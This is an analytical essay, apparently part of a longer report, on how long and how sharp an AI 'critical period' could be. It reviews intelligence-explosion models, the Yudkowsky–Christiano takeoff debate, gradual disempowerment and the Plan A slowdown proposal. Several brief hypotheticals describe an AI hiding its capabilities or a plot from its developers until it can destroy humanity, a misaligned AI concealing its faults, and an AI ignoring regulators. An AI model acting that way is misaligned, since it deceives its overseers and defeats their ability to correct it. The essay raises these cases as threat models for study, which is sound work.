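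The exponent *r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. To double *S*, the AI must therefore multiply *R* by 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new research as the one before. But the AI also works twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before.

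The table assumes that the first doubling takes two months.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Four doublings (16-fold) | Ten doublings (1,024-fold) | The tenth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% shorter | 5 months | 7 months | 3 days |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 7 months | 13 months | 3 weeks |
| 1 | The same | 8 months | 20 months | 2 months |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 13 months | Nearly 9 years | 2 years 5 months |

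In every row, ideas become harder to find. When *r* is 2, each doubling still needs 41% more research than the last, but the AI works 100% faster, so progress accelerates. When *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 169% more research, and progress slows.

How much *r* matters depends on how many software doublings separate automated research from uncontrollable superintelligence, which nobody knows. If it takes four, the period lasts between 5 and 13 months for any *r* in the table. If it takes ten, the period lasts between 7 months and nearly 9 years. An eleventh doubling would add two days at the top of the table and more than three years at the bottom.

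Every duration in the table is also proportional to the length of the first doubling. In a report for Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated that AI software was becoming twice as efficient about every six months, and guessed that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, every duration would halve.

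With a first doubling of one month and an *r* of 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson call this a "fizzle" because progress keeps slowing. A fizzle could still leave people very little time, because it would start from AI that could do all AI research and, they think, would be roughly as fast as AI was already improving from better software and more chips combined.

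At the other extreme, when *r* is 2, the model absurdly implies that infinitely many doublings would follow the tenth within one week. There is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, so *r* must eventually fall, reaching zero when no further improvement is possible. Nobody knows how far away that limit is. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) took its evidence on the limit from interviews in which people guessed how much more efficient than the human brain AI could become. One of its authors later agreed with critics that the paper's range was much too narrow and that very large explosions deserved more weight.

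### The evidence on *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew in the years when people did nearly all the research. Across many kinds of algorithm, for example, the median improvement was about 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 4, though Eth and Davidson warn against relying heavily on this estimate.

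Eth and Davidson gave more weight to image recognition, for which the research group Epoch AI estimated an *r* of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's other central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and abilities that earlier systems lacked. Eth and Davidson thought that each of these might double *r*, and their best guess was about 1 to 4.

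Eth and Davidson then cut the range to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers had been getting more and more chips while making this progress. In the simple model, with a first doubling of two months, ten doublings would take 7 months at the top of that range and 170 years at the bottom. They put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60%, if the supply of chips stayed fixed and nobody deliberately slowed progress.

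Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions whether a single *r* can describe the feedback. In the usual model, enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much research AI gets out of each chip on tasks it can do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do).

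Progress has to be fast enough both in lowering the cost of running AI and in widening the range of tasks it can do. If AI became a million times cheaper to run but still could not choose which experiments were worth doing, the company would have to wait for the people who could. If AI learned to do every task but became no cheaper to run, the company would have to spread the same chips over more tasks.

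For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates an *r* of 1.07. Each year, algorithms have made AI about 2.5 times as efficient, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. If the first doubling took two months, ten doublings would take about 16 months. But the plausible range for this *r* is 0.45 to 2.52. In the simple model, ten doublings would take about 600 years at the low end of that range and just under six months at the high end.

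The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45, well above 1. It is based on METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that an AI completes half the time. Tadepalli combines the growth of this horizon with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. This assumes that length is what makes a task hard for AI, but a five-minute decision about which project to cancel might be harder to automate than a week of programming.

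Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values, and progress accelerated without limit in 49% of them. The method gives each published estimate some weight, and some of those estimates may be badly wrong, so 49% is not the probability of an explosion.

### Research that AI only partly does

The simple model begins with AI doing all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether the feedback could already sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

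Their condition multiplies three quantities: the return to research, which is the same as *r*; the extra research a company gets done when its AI gains a point; and the points its AI gains when its algorithms improve. They take the first as 1 and the third as about 6.5. Progress therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes the company's research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

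They put the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. Between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and its engineers came to report that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated, so the true gain per point may be lower.

But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If each of the first eight points had added only 5%, each of the last eight would have had to add about 13% to produce the same fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is strengthening and do not rule out that it could soon become self-sustaining.

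AI-driven acceleration of AI progress could also sustain itself for a while and then stop. If half of a company's cost of training a model came from a process that AI could improve and half from one that it could not, the company's overall efficiency would only double even if AI made the first half free. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work that it can check quickly, such as making existing models cheaper to run. A company in a growth spurt might mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion when its efficiency could double only once more before the gains stopped.

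### Experiments and training time

Even AI that can do every research task has to wait for the results of experiments. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson called this the strongest objection to very fast software progress. In an extreme version of the objection, no amount of AI labour would make progress more than two or three times as fast. If software now doubles every six months, a threefold limit means that each doubling takes at least two months and ten doublings take at least 20 months, however high *r* is.

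Eth and Davidson list several ways round the shortage of chips. More efficient software reduces the computation each experiment needs, and AI researchers with time to spare could design experiments better and stop them as soon as the answer was clear. They might also learn what they need from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. But if the best model keeps growing, the smallest informative experiment may grow too, which would cancel much of the gain.

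In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this question using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their main analysis, companies could readily replace computing power with research labour, so a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion. When they instead assumed that progress depends on experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, computing power could remain a bottleneck however many AI researchers a company had. Cunningham and colleagues regard these findings as inconclusive.

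A related worry is that many past improvements helped only because training runs kept growing. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. If future improvements are like that, a company with a fixed number of chips would soon have better algorithms than it could use. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected to have more chips every year. If they knew they would get no more, they might look for different methods.

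The main training run for a leading model can also take months, but companies could shorten it by giving up some of the improvement. In Davidson's example, a company has made its software 10,000 times better and would normally train for three months. It could train for one month instead and still get a 3,333-fold improvement.

A shortage of experiments might prevent an explosion, but retraining would only delay it. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. At 75%, they will fit into eight. Davidson estimated that retraining would make the passage from automated research to superhuman AI between one and three times as long. The 13 months in the table for an *r* of 1.2 would then become 13 to 38 months.

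### Davidson's takeoff model

The takeoff model in Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy starts earlier, when AI can do only some of the economy's work. It measures progress in effective compute, the computation used to train an AI multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A company that trains its next AI with four times as much computation, and with algorithms three times as efficient, increases its effective compute 12-fold.

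Davidson estimated how much effective compute an AI would need to do a given share of all tasks. No direct measurement exists, so he combined seven kinds of evidence, including how animal behaviour varies with brain size. His central estimate was that AI able to do every task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them.

In the early-2025 update of Davidson's model, effective compute grows about 12-fold a year. That is 1.08 factors of ten, so crossing a gap of four factors of ten takes 4/1.08, or about 3.7 years. Davidson originally assumed growth of about 2.5-fold a year, at which the same gap would take ten years.

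This estimate doesn't account for any speedup from AI itself. In the full model, AI does more and more of the research as it crosses the gap, and its success attracts investment, which both shorten the crossing. The acceleration is greatest at the end. In the update's central scenario, the effective compute of the largest models grows about ten-billion-fold in 2028 and 2029.

Growth could also slow. The 12-fold figure depends on companies increasing their spending on chips about 2.5-fold each year, which they could keep up only until about 2030 by the update's estimate. If the computation used in training stopped growing and algorithms still tripled in efficiency every year, crossing the gap would take 8.4 years without AI's help.

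### How the early-2025 forecast has fared

The update also made predictions that people can now check. It estimated that the best models of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In its central scenario, that share rises to at least 10% by the end of 2025, at least 20% by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and 100% by the end of 2028.

The most comparable measurement is Anthropic's, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The forecast covers tasks that AI could do with suitable tools, while Anthropic measured work that AI did with little supervision. AI can usually do more than people have entrusted to it, so the 1% in March does not show that the 10% forecast for 2025 was wrong. By the same reasoning, the 26% in August suggests that AI reached the level forecast for 2026 some months early, at least at Anthropic.

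Some of the less exact predictions also look right. The update predicted that the leading companies' revenue would grow three- to tenfold in 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of about threefold a year, with Anthropic well above that. It also predicted that public products would fall further behind the best models during 2026. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses in encryption with models that the public could not use.

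The aggressive scenario, in which AI could do all the work in the economy in 2026, has proved wrong. The central scenario has been accurate so far, but only the easier part of its forecast has been tested, since several other models would also have predicted steady growth up to 20%. The models' predictions differ between 20% and 100%, where AI's own contribution matters most.

### Later forecasts

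In February 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave an unusually wide range of estimates for how much faster progress would become once AI had automated a company's research. His median was about 20 times as fast for a few months or years. In his 25th-percentile case, progress would be barely faster than before, because the AI researchers would all be limited by the same supply of chips. His median estimate for algorithms was that they would become between 100,000 and a million times as efficient within a year of full automation.

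That is 17 to 20 doublings in a year, which the simple model can produce in different ways. If the first doubling takes two months, *r* has to be about 1.3, and progress accelerates all year. If progress is 20 times as fast from the first day, and the first doubling takes nine days instead of six months, an *r* of about 0.9 is enough, and progress slows all year. So two people could agree on Greenblatt's forecast for the year but disagree about whether an intelligence explosion was under way.

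In 2026 Greenblatt moved his forecast for the start of the period earlier. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little below 30%, up from about 15% shortly before. He called his guesses unstable. The new figure is close to his February 2025 estimate of a 25% chance within four years.

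The start date also affects the length. Eth and Davidson argue that the sooner AI automates research, the more easy progress will be left to make, so *r* is more likely to be above 1. On that view, a period that begins soon would probably also be short.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, expects much of the acceleration to come from research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. In its AI Futures Model, AI first automates all coding and then surpasses the best people in taste. Superhuman taste would help make up for the shortage of chips. If AI chose experiments so well that it learned twice as much from each one, the effect would be much the same as having twice as many chips.

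METR's simpler model, which one of its researchers based on the AI Futures Model, omits both of these steps and makes deliberately cautious assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most of its simulations, AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035. Reaching the bottom of that range would require no acceleration, because algorithms that kept tripling in efficiency every year from early 2026 would be nearly 20,000 times as efficient by 2035. The top of the range is about 500 times that figure.

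In a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR also asked experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025 the experts gave a median chance of 20% and the superforecasters gave 8%. At triple the rate, the four factors of ten in Davidson's model would take about 15 months instead of 3.7 years.

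Nine months later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without help. Greenblatt's figure for the same date was just under 30%, but Clark's event is easier to reach. An AI might build a successor alone, slowly and at great expense, while the company still got better results by employing people.

### Data and assumptions

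Some of the disagreement about length is over facts that AI companies could publish, the most important being how fast software is becoming more efficient. Estimates range from about 1.1-fold a year, counting only gains that don't depend on scale, to tenfold, counting every kind of improvement. Dividing each by the same growth in staff gives an *r* between 0.1 and 2.7. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never happened when efficiency growth was in the slowest fifth of its range, and happened 85% of the time when it was in the fastest fifth. Learning this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for learning all the other inputs together.

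Other differences would remain even if everyone had the same data. Suppose two forecasters agree that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. One counts only staff as research effort, which grows 2.4-fold a year, and gets an *r* of about 1.3. The other also counts chips, which makes research effort grow about threefold a year, and gets an *r* of 1. If the first doubling takes two months, the first forecaster expects ten doublings in 11 months and the second expects them in 20. They disagree about how much of past progress came from researchers and how much from their chips, which is hard to tell from records of years when both grew together.

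Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which companies would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

No experiment today can show how far software can improve while the chips stay the same, or whether AI will develop better research taste than any person. Forecasters have to make assumptions about both, and these explain much of the difference between the AI Futures Project's forecasts and METR's cautious ones. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiments and full automation, so even perfect data on efficiency would not settle how long the period would last.

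Once AI had automated a company's research, the company could estimate *r* from its own progress. If the first doubling took two months, a second doubling that took six weeks would suggest an *r* of about 2, while one that took nearly twelve weeks would suggest an *r* of about 0.7. But if *r* were 2, more than half of the time needed for ten doublings would have passed by the time the company finished the second doubling.

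## Sharp interval or gradual stretch

In the simple model of the feedback loop, AI software improves smoothly, but the first doubling can take two months and the tenth only three days. Whether such a period starts and ends sharply depends on whether we mean a jump in capability, people suddenly noticing, or a group suddenly losing its influence. Each can happen without the others, and people who disagree about whether the transition will be sharp or gradual often have different ones in mind.

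Steady progress can surprise nearly everyone. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only roughly. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor journal paper about better test scores, while the rise from 66 to 200 transforms all of society within the year.

Capability can also jump without any sudden change outside the company. Suppose a company makes one discovery that triples its best model's abilities overnight, keeps it secret, and releases slightly better products over the next year. Outsiders see gradual progress, and a government that could have closed the company's data centres before the discovery can still close them.

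A group can also lose its influence in a day even if AI progress is steady and public. For example, a foundation that planned to buy AI labour would lose its influence this way if the leading company stopped selling its best model.

An AI could make its own steady progress look sudden by hiding it. In another example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI that wants to destroy humanity has an IQ of 200 and needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could do so. Its IQ doubles every six months, so its best plan is to pretend to be weaker for a year. People would then notice the danger at the same moment they lost their influence, even though the AI's capability had grown steadily.

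### Yudkowsky's case for a threshold

Yudkowsky expects capability itself to jump, and his main evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Human brains evolved for tasks like chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, but they are general enough to design nuclear power plants. A fairly small change to an ape's brain produced this generality. Yudkowsky concludes that AI developers might also come across a design that can suddenly do far more kinds of work. They could then run it on a hundred times as many chips and use it to design its successor.

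Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in an exchange that began with Yudkowsky's comments on a 2018 essay by Christiano. Yudkowsky objected to the idea that a system with 95% of the technology should have at least a tenth of the effect. He pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also argued that small improvements can change what an AI chooses to do. An AI that could hide only 95% of a plot from its developers would wait, because they would catch it, but it might act once it could hide the whole plot.

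He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, but grows until something stops it if each leads to 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the first has shrunk to about 1/22,000 of its original size and the second has grown about 22,000-fold.

After 100 generations, however, the first is only about 10% smaller than it was and the second about 10% larger. The threshold produces a sudden change in a nuclear pile because a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. New generations of AI models have so far taken months, so a feedback loop that had only just become self-sustaining might look much like one that had not. The comparison supports a sharp start only if AI can improve itself many times in quick succession. Yudkowsky thinks it can, and expects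 AI to go from mediocre to great at self-improvement in perhaps a month, or even an hour.

### Christiano's case for continuity

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expects weaker AI systems to have radically transformed the world before anyone builds a very powerful one, largely for economic reasons. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could probably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed it. That earlier system would have earned enormous profits in the meantime. Because many companies are looking for such opportunities, they are unlikely to leave a large and easy improvement for later.

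He gives the same reason for doubting the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for scientific ability, so it could leave simple improvements to that ability unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to have a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump overnight only because nobody had tried to sell anything before.

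Yudkowsky accepts that progress should look somewhat different when developers are aiming for generality. But he argues that humans still prove such general designs exist, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that nobody has shown that slightly less general AI systems will come first and transform the economy. The evidence from past technologies is inconclusive. Chess programs improved gradually for decades, while AlphaGo was suddenly much better at Go than any earlier program. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

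If Christiano is right, people can test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments will have time to get involved, though no single group will control the outcome. If Yudkowsky is right, safety researchers have to finish their work before they see the kind of system it is for.

### The four-year test

To tell the two cases apart, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, which doubles output roughly every 25 years. "Slow" is relative here, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for takeoffs that last decades or centuries, as the research group AI Impacts notes.

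Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at around 5% until AI kills everyone. He thinks regulation will keep weaker systems from having much effect on the economy. An AI that could build houses cheaply, for example, would still need permission to build them.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* and its comments explain that the test can also give a surprising answer without any sudden jump. Suppose AI can replace people perfectly, so that world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equal to human output to three times as much. During the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to match human output. With some ordinary growth in human output, this just about doubles the economy, so the takeoff counts as slow.

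If AI output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling of world output begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people. Over the previous four years, AI has added 12.5% to world output, far short of doubling it, so the takeoff counts as fast. AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases, so the test measures how much economic warning there is, not whether capability jumps.

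A commenter on that post who appears to be Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50% because of this arithmetic, with most of the increase coming from cases close to the boundary. He still put the chance of a truly abrupt jump below 10%. He expected people and AI to produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, which would make AI's economic effects appear earlier. He also thought the result could depend on how economists valued AI's research compared with its other work.

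The invented timeline is almost certainly a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. Superintelligence arrives in September 2031. If world output doubled over the following year, a slow takeoff would require an earlier four-year doubling that began by September 2027. Annual growth would then have to jump from about 3% to 19% more than two years before AI automated AI research.

### Continuous progress that is too fast

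Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* explains how AI progress could be gradual and still be dangerous by comparing it to the slopes of Mount Everest. The slopes are continuous, since points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height, but they would be dangerous to ski down.

The important question for a legislature is how far AI advances in the time it takes to pass a law. If that takes two years and AI capability doubles every year, AI is four times as capable when the law takes effect as when work on it began. If capability doubles every three months, AI is 256 times as capable, and the law may be about systems that nobody uses any more.

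Even a long warning helps only if people act on it. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2021, COVID was arriving in fairly predictable waves, but rich countries that had most of the vaccine they needed were not rushing to build more factories. He thought people who worry about AI too easily imagine everyone else reacting to warning signs as they would.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. They distinguish inventing a technology from turning it into useful products (innovation) and from its spread through society (diffusion). In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention and a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation. Diffusion requires law firms to adopt the tool widely, which may take far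 longer than building it.

On the gradual view, no capability starts a decisive period. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that no threshold will lead to sudden effects, and that a company announcing it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act. They also ask why it isn't obvious whether anyone has built AGI, if it is so momentous. Narayanan recommends that governments make society more resilient and help AI spread.

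The blogger oliviahelens replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this does not make it like earlier technologies. AI research is an exception to slow diffusion because the company that invents a model is also its first user. A law firm is unlikely to change its work as quickly as Anthropic changed its research between March and August 2026.

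Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that adoption will be slow, but draws the opposite conclusion, because regulators who can delay a self-driving car cannot delay an AI that is able to ignore them. Slow adoption gives everyone time to adapt if AI can have large effects only when people choose to deploy it, but it only hides the danger if AI can act without permission. People can therefore agree about how fast companies and governments will adopt AI and still disagree about whether there will be a critical period.

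### Gradual disempowerment

Human influence could also decline without any AI seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and think. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Voting and consumer choice may also give people less control, and losses of influence in one area can speed up losses in another. For instance, a company that no longer needs workers can use its wealth to influence politics.

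Suppose a general strike could bring a country to a halt in 2030 but would go almost unnoticed in 2050. Strikers would have lost nearly all their power, but perhaps no more than a tenth of it in any single year. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten similarly notes that ordinary market competition could lead to bad outcomes even without superintelligence.

One reply is that people would notice their influence declining and could stop it. They would still have votes for much of that time, and they could ask AI advisers which laws would preserve it. This reply is more plausible if the advisers are trustworthy and progress is slow. Competition between countries weakens it, because a country that kept people in jobs AI could do better might fall behind one that did not. Voters might also welcome each step, since each would make them richer.

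A gradual decline could still have a decisive stretch, during which people have enough power left to reverse it and enough evidence to want to. That stretch would be hard to date, for the same reasons as any point of no return, and might last decades. Someone worried about this danger would watch how much governments depend on their citizens, since they would learn little from tests of what the best AI can do.

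### Several windows

An intermediate view is that there are several critical periods, each for a different problem, because different problems have different milestones. Helen Toner (2026), who thinks people should stop using the term "AGI", advises anyone who predicts a great change to name the milestone that would trigger it and explain why it would.

| Problem | When the window opens | When it closes |
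|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | AI can find and repair most serious flaws in software | Attackers have equally good AI |
| Alignment | AI can do much of the research | People can no longer correct a misaligned AI |
| Distribution of power | Already open, since governments can make rules about who controls advanced AI | One group has an advantage that nobody else can undo |

The window for cyber defence may close first. In August 2026, when AI could still do only part of alignment research, the companies that warned of AI-enabled attacks thought only months remained. The window for distributing power may stay open after the one for alignment has closed, if a superintelligence is trustworthy but people still disagree about whom it should serve. A single start date for all three windows would come too late for a hospital that had to repair its systems in 2026.

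If AI progress speeds up enough, however, the windows will close at nearly the same time. Suppose that at today's pace they would close in two, five and nine years. If progress becomes ten times as fast after one year, they will close about 13, 17 and 22 months from now. The gap between the first closing and the last shrinks from seven years to about eight months. A government with one small team of experts would then face all three problems at once, and that team could reasonably speak of a single critical period.

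### Decisions with blurred edges

A period can be useful for planning without having an exact beginning, but how useful it is depends on the decision.

Suppose a foundation must decide by the end of 2028 whether to lease chips for the next few years. The lease costs $100 million and will save the foundation $400 million if crunch time begins before 2031, but nothing otherwise. The foundation should sign if the chance of crunch time beginning before 2031 is above 25%. That chance might be 40% under a strict definition of crunch time and 55% under a looser one. The foundation should sign in either case, so it doesn't need to settle the definition.

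If the strict definition gives 15%, the choice of definition matters. The foundation should then ask what would make the chips worth $400 million to it. They would probably be worth that much if AI labour had become both very useful and very expensive. The foundation can estimate the chance of that directly, without deciding when crunch time begins.

Unclear boundaries matter even less when people can increase their response gradually as AI advances. Suppose a government plans to hire 100 auditors to inspect AI companies once AI does half of the research at the leading company. If the true share is 52% but officials measure it as 48%, they hire none. If they instead hire two auditors for every percentage point, the same error leaves them with 96 auditors instead of 104.

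Scaling up works only if people can do it as fast as AI advances. If the share rises by 25 percentage points in five months and hiring takes six, the office will always be more than 50 auditors short. To avoid this, it would have to hire for the share it expected in six months, which would require a forecast but still not an exact start date.

### What 25 AI researchers expected

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to discuss these questions and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were at universities. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

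Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but in 16 interviews participants gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five limits on data. In 17 interviews, participants worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, which could happen without any jump in capability.

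Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, while those at universities more often saw obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. The university researchers were more sceptical of an intelligence explosion, but if they are right that it needs a breakthrough, it could start more abruptly than the company researchers expect. Among the company researchers, one called the singularity an event horizon beyond which he could not see, while another thought the change was already happening and would remain gradual.

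Participants offered several explanations for the divide. Company researchers had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another, and their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improvement. University researchers who raised the subject risked looking like crackpots. But companies also have a financial reason to exaggerate the pace of progress, and they attract people who already believe it is rapid.

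Field and colleagues did not choose their 25 participants at random, and they recruited some because they had published on self-improving AI, so the counts do not describe AI researchers in general. The interviews also took place before the rapid automation that Anthropic measured in 2026, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

Many participants expected companies to keep AI that could do AI research for internal use, which would make the public more likely to learn of it late and suddenly. The paper's abstract reports 17 of 25 participants holding this view, but its main text reports half of the 20 who gave a clear answer. Participants disagreed about whether governments should set "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response. One objection was that a threshold precise enough to enforce may no longer track the danger it was meant for. Almost all favoured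 making companies more transparent, which would also give officials the figures they need to scale up a response.

### Choosing a longer period

Governments partly determine how long the period lasts. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ties the time available for safety work to political will. Strong international cooperation could provide about ten years, while action by the US government alone could provide one to three. If governments do nothing, a leading company willing to use up its lead could provide two to nine months.

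In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, a detailed plan for the longest of these. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China agree to slow down and it arrives in 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that development would take maybe a decade or so instead of a single year (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

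Under the agreement described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two countries would take control of the supply of new chips, find an estimated 98.5% of existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. They would set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts. They would keep the AI systems in secure data centres and use them to work on alignment, much as Carlsmith suggests doing in the useful window.

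Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough for this. Developers may have to stop and start again several times, and a misaligned AI could hide its faults until it was too late. But the pause cannot safely last indefinitely. Arms-control treaties tend to collapse within a few decades, better algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on a few hidden computers, and the authors estimate that a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could produce an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than ten years. These limits suggest a period of a decade or two.

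Life would still change quickly during the slowdown. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, Kokotajlo describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by 2036–37. The plan would therefore reduce the danger of a sudden takeover but bring about the conditions that worry Kulveit and colleagues. The plan includes paying everyone a dividend, publishing AI research and spreading advanced AI among many companies and countries. The dividend would replace people's wages, but governments would still not need their work.

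The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. A commenter on the announcement doubted that political leaders would accept the premise of a race to superintelligence by 2028, and thought that leaders who did accept it might simply take over the AI companies.

A failed slowdown could make the critical period shorter than if nobody had tried one. Chips would keep accumulating during the agreement, and Kokotajlo says that if it broke down, companies might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. If that made progress three times as fast, a period that would have lasted twelve months would last four. Plan A therefore calls for destroying data centres built after the deal if the deal collapses.

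## What would count as a sign

Plan A and most other proposals for the critical period depend on people noticing in time that it has begun or soon will. Which signs they should look for depends on how they define the period. In Cotra's main usage, crunch time begins when AI takes over the research at a leading AI company, so the best evidence is likely to come from inside such companies.

### What a good sign needs

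A good sign comes early enough to act on, is hard to dismiss, is visible outside the companies, and relates to a stated condition for the start of the critical period. Few signs meet all four criteria. A leaked memo about AI doing nearly all of a company's research would be early and relevant, but the company could deny it. A sharp rise in unemployment would be public and hard to deny, but AI could cause one without doing any AI research.

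Early signs tend to be weak because they are indirect. A high score on a test suggests that AI could speed up research, but only faster research can confirm it, and by then the period has begun. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that it is difficult to find evidence that gives early warning but is hard for sceptics to dismiss as unrealistic. People who expect slow change can also explain away early signs by pointing out that people predicted television, computers and the internet would transform the economy, yet growth in the richest countries stayed at about 2% a year.

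### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that every sign of AGI will be easy to dismiss until AGI exists. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Students in groups were trying to look calm while checking whether anyone else was worried.

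A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky expected many signs that advanced AI was coming, but no shared signal that would let people act on them without looking foolish.

Part of his case is historical. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he produced one three years later. Most other people knew even less and learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

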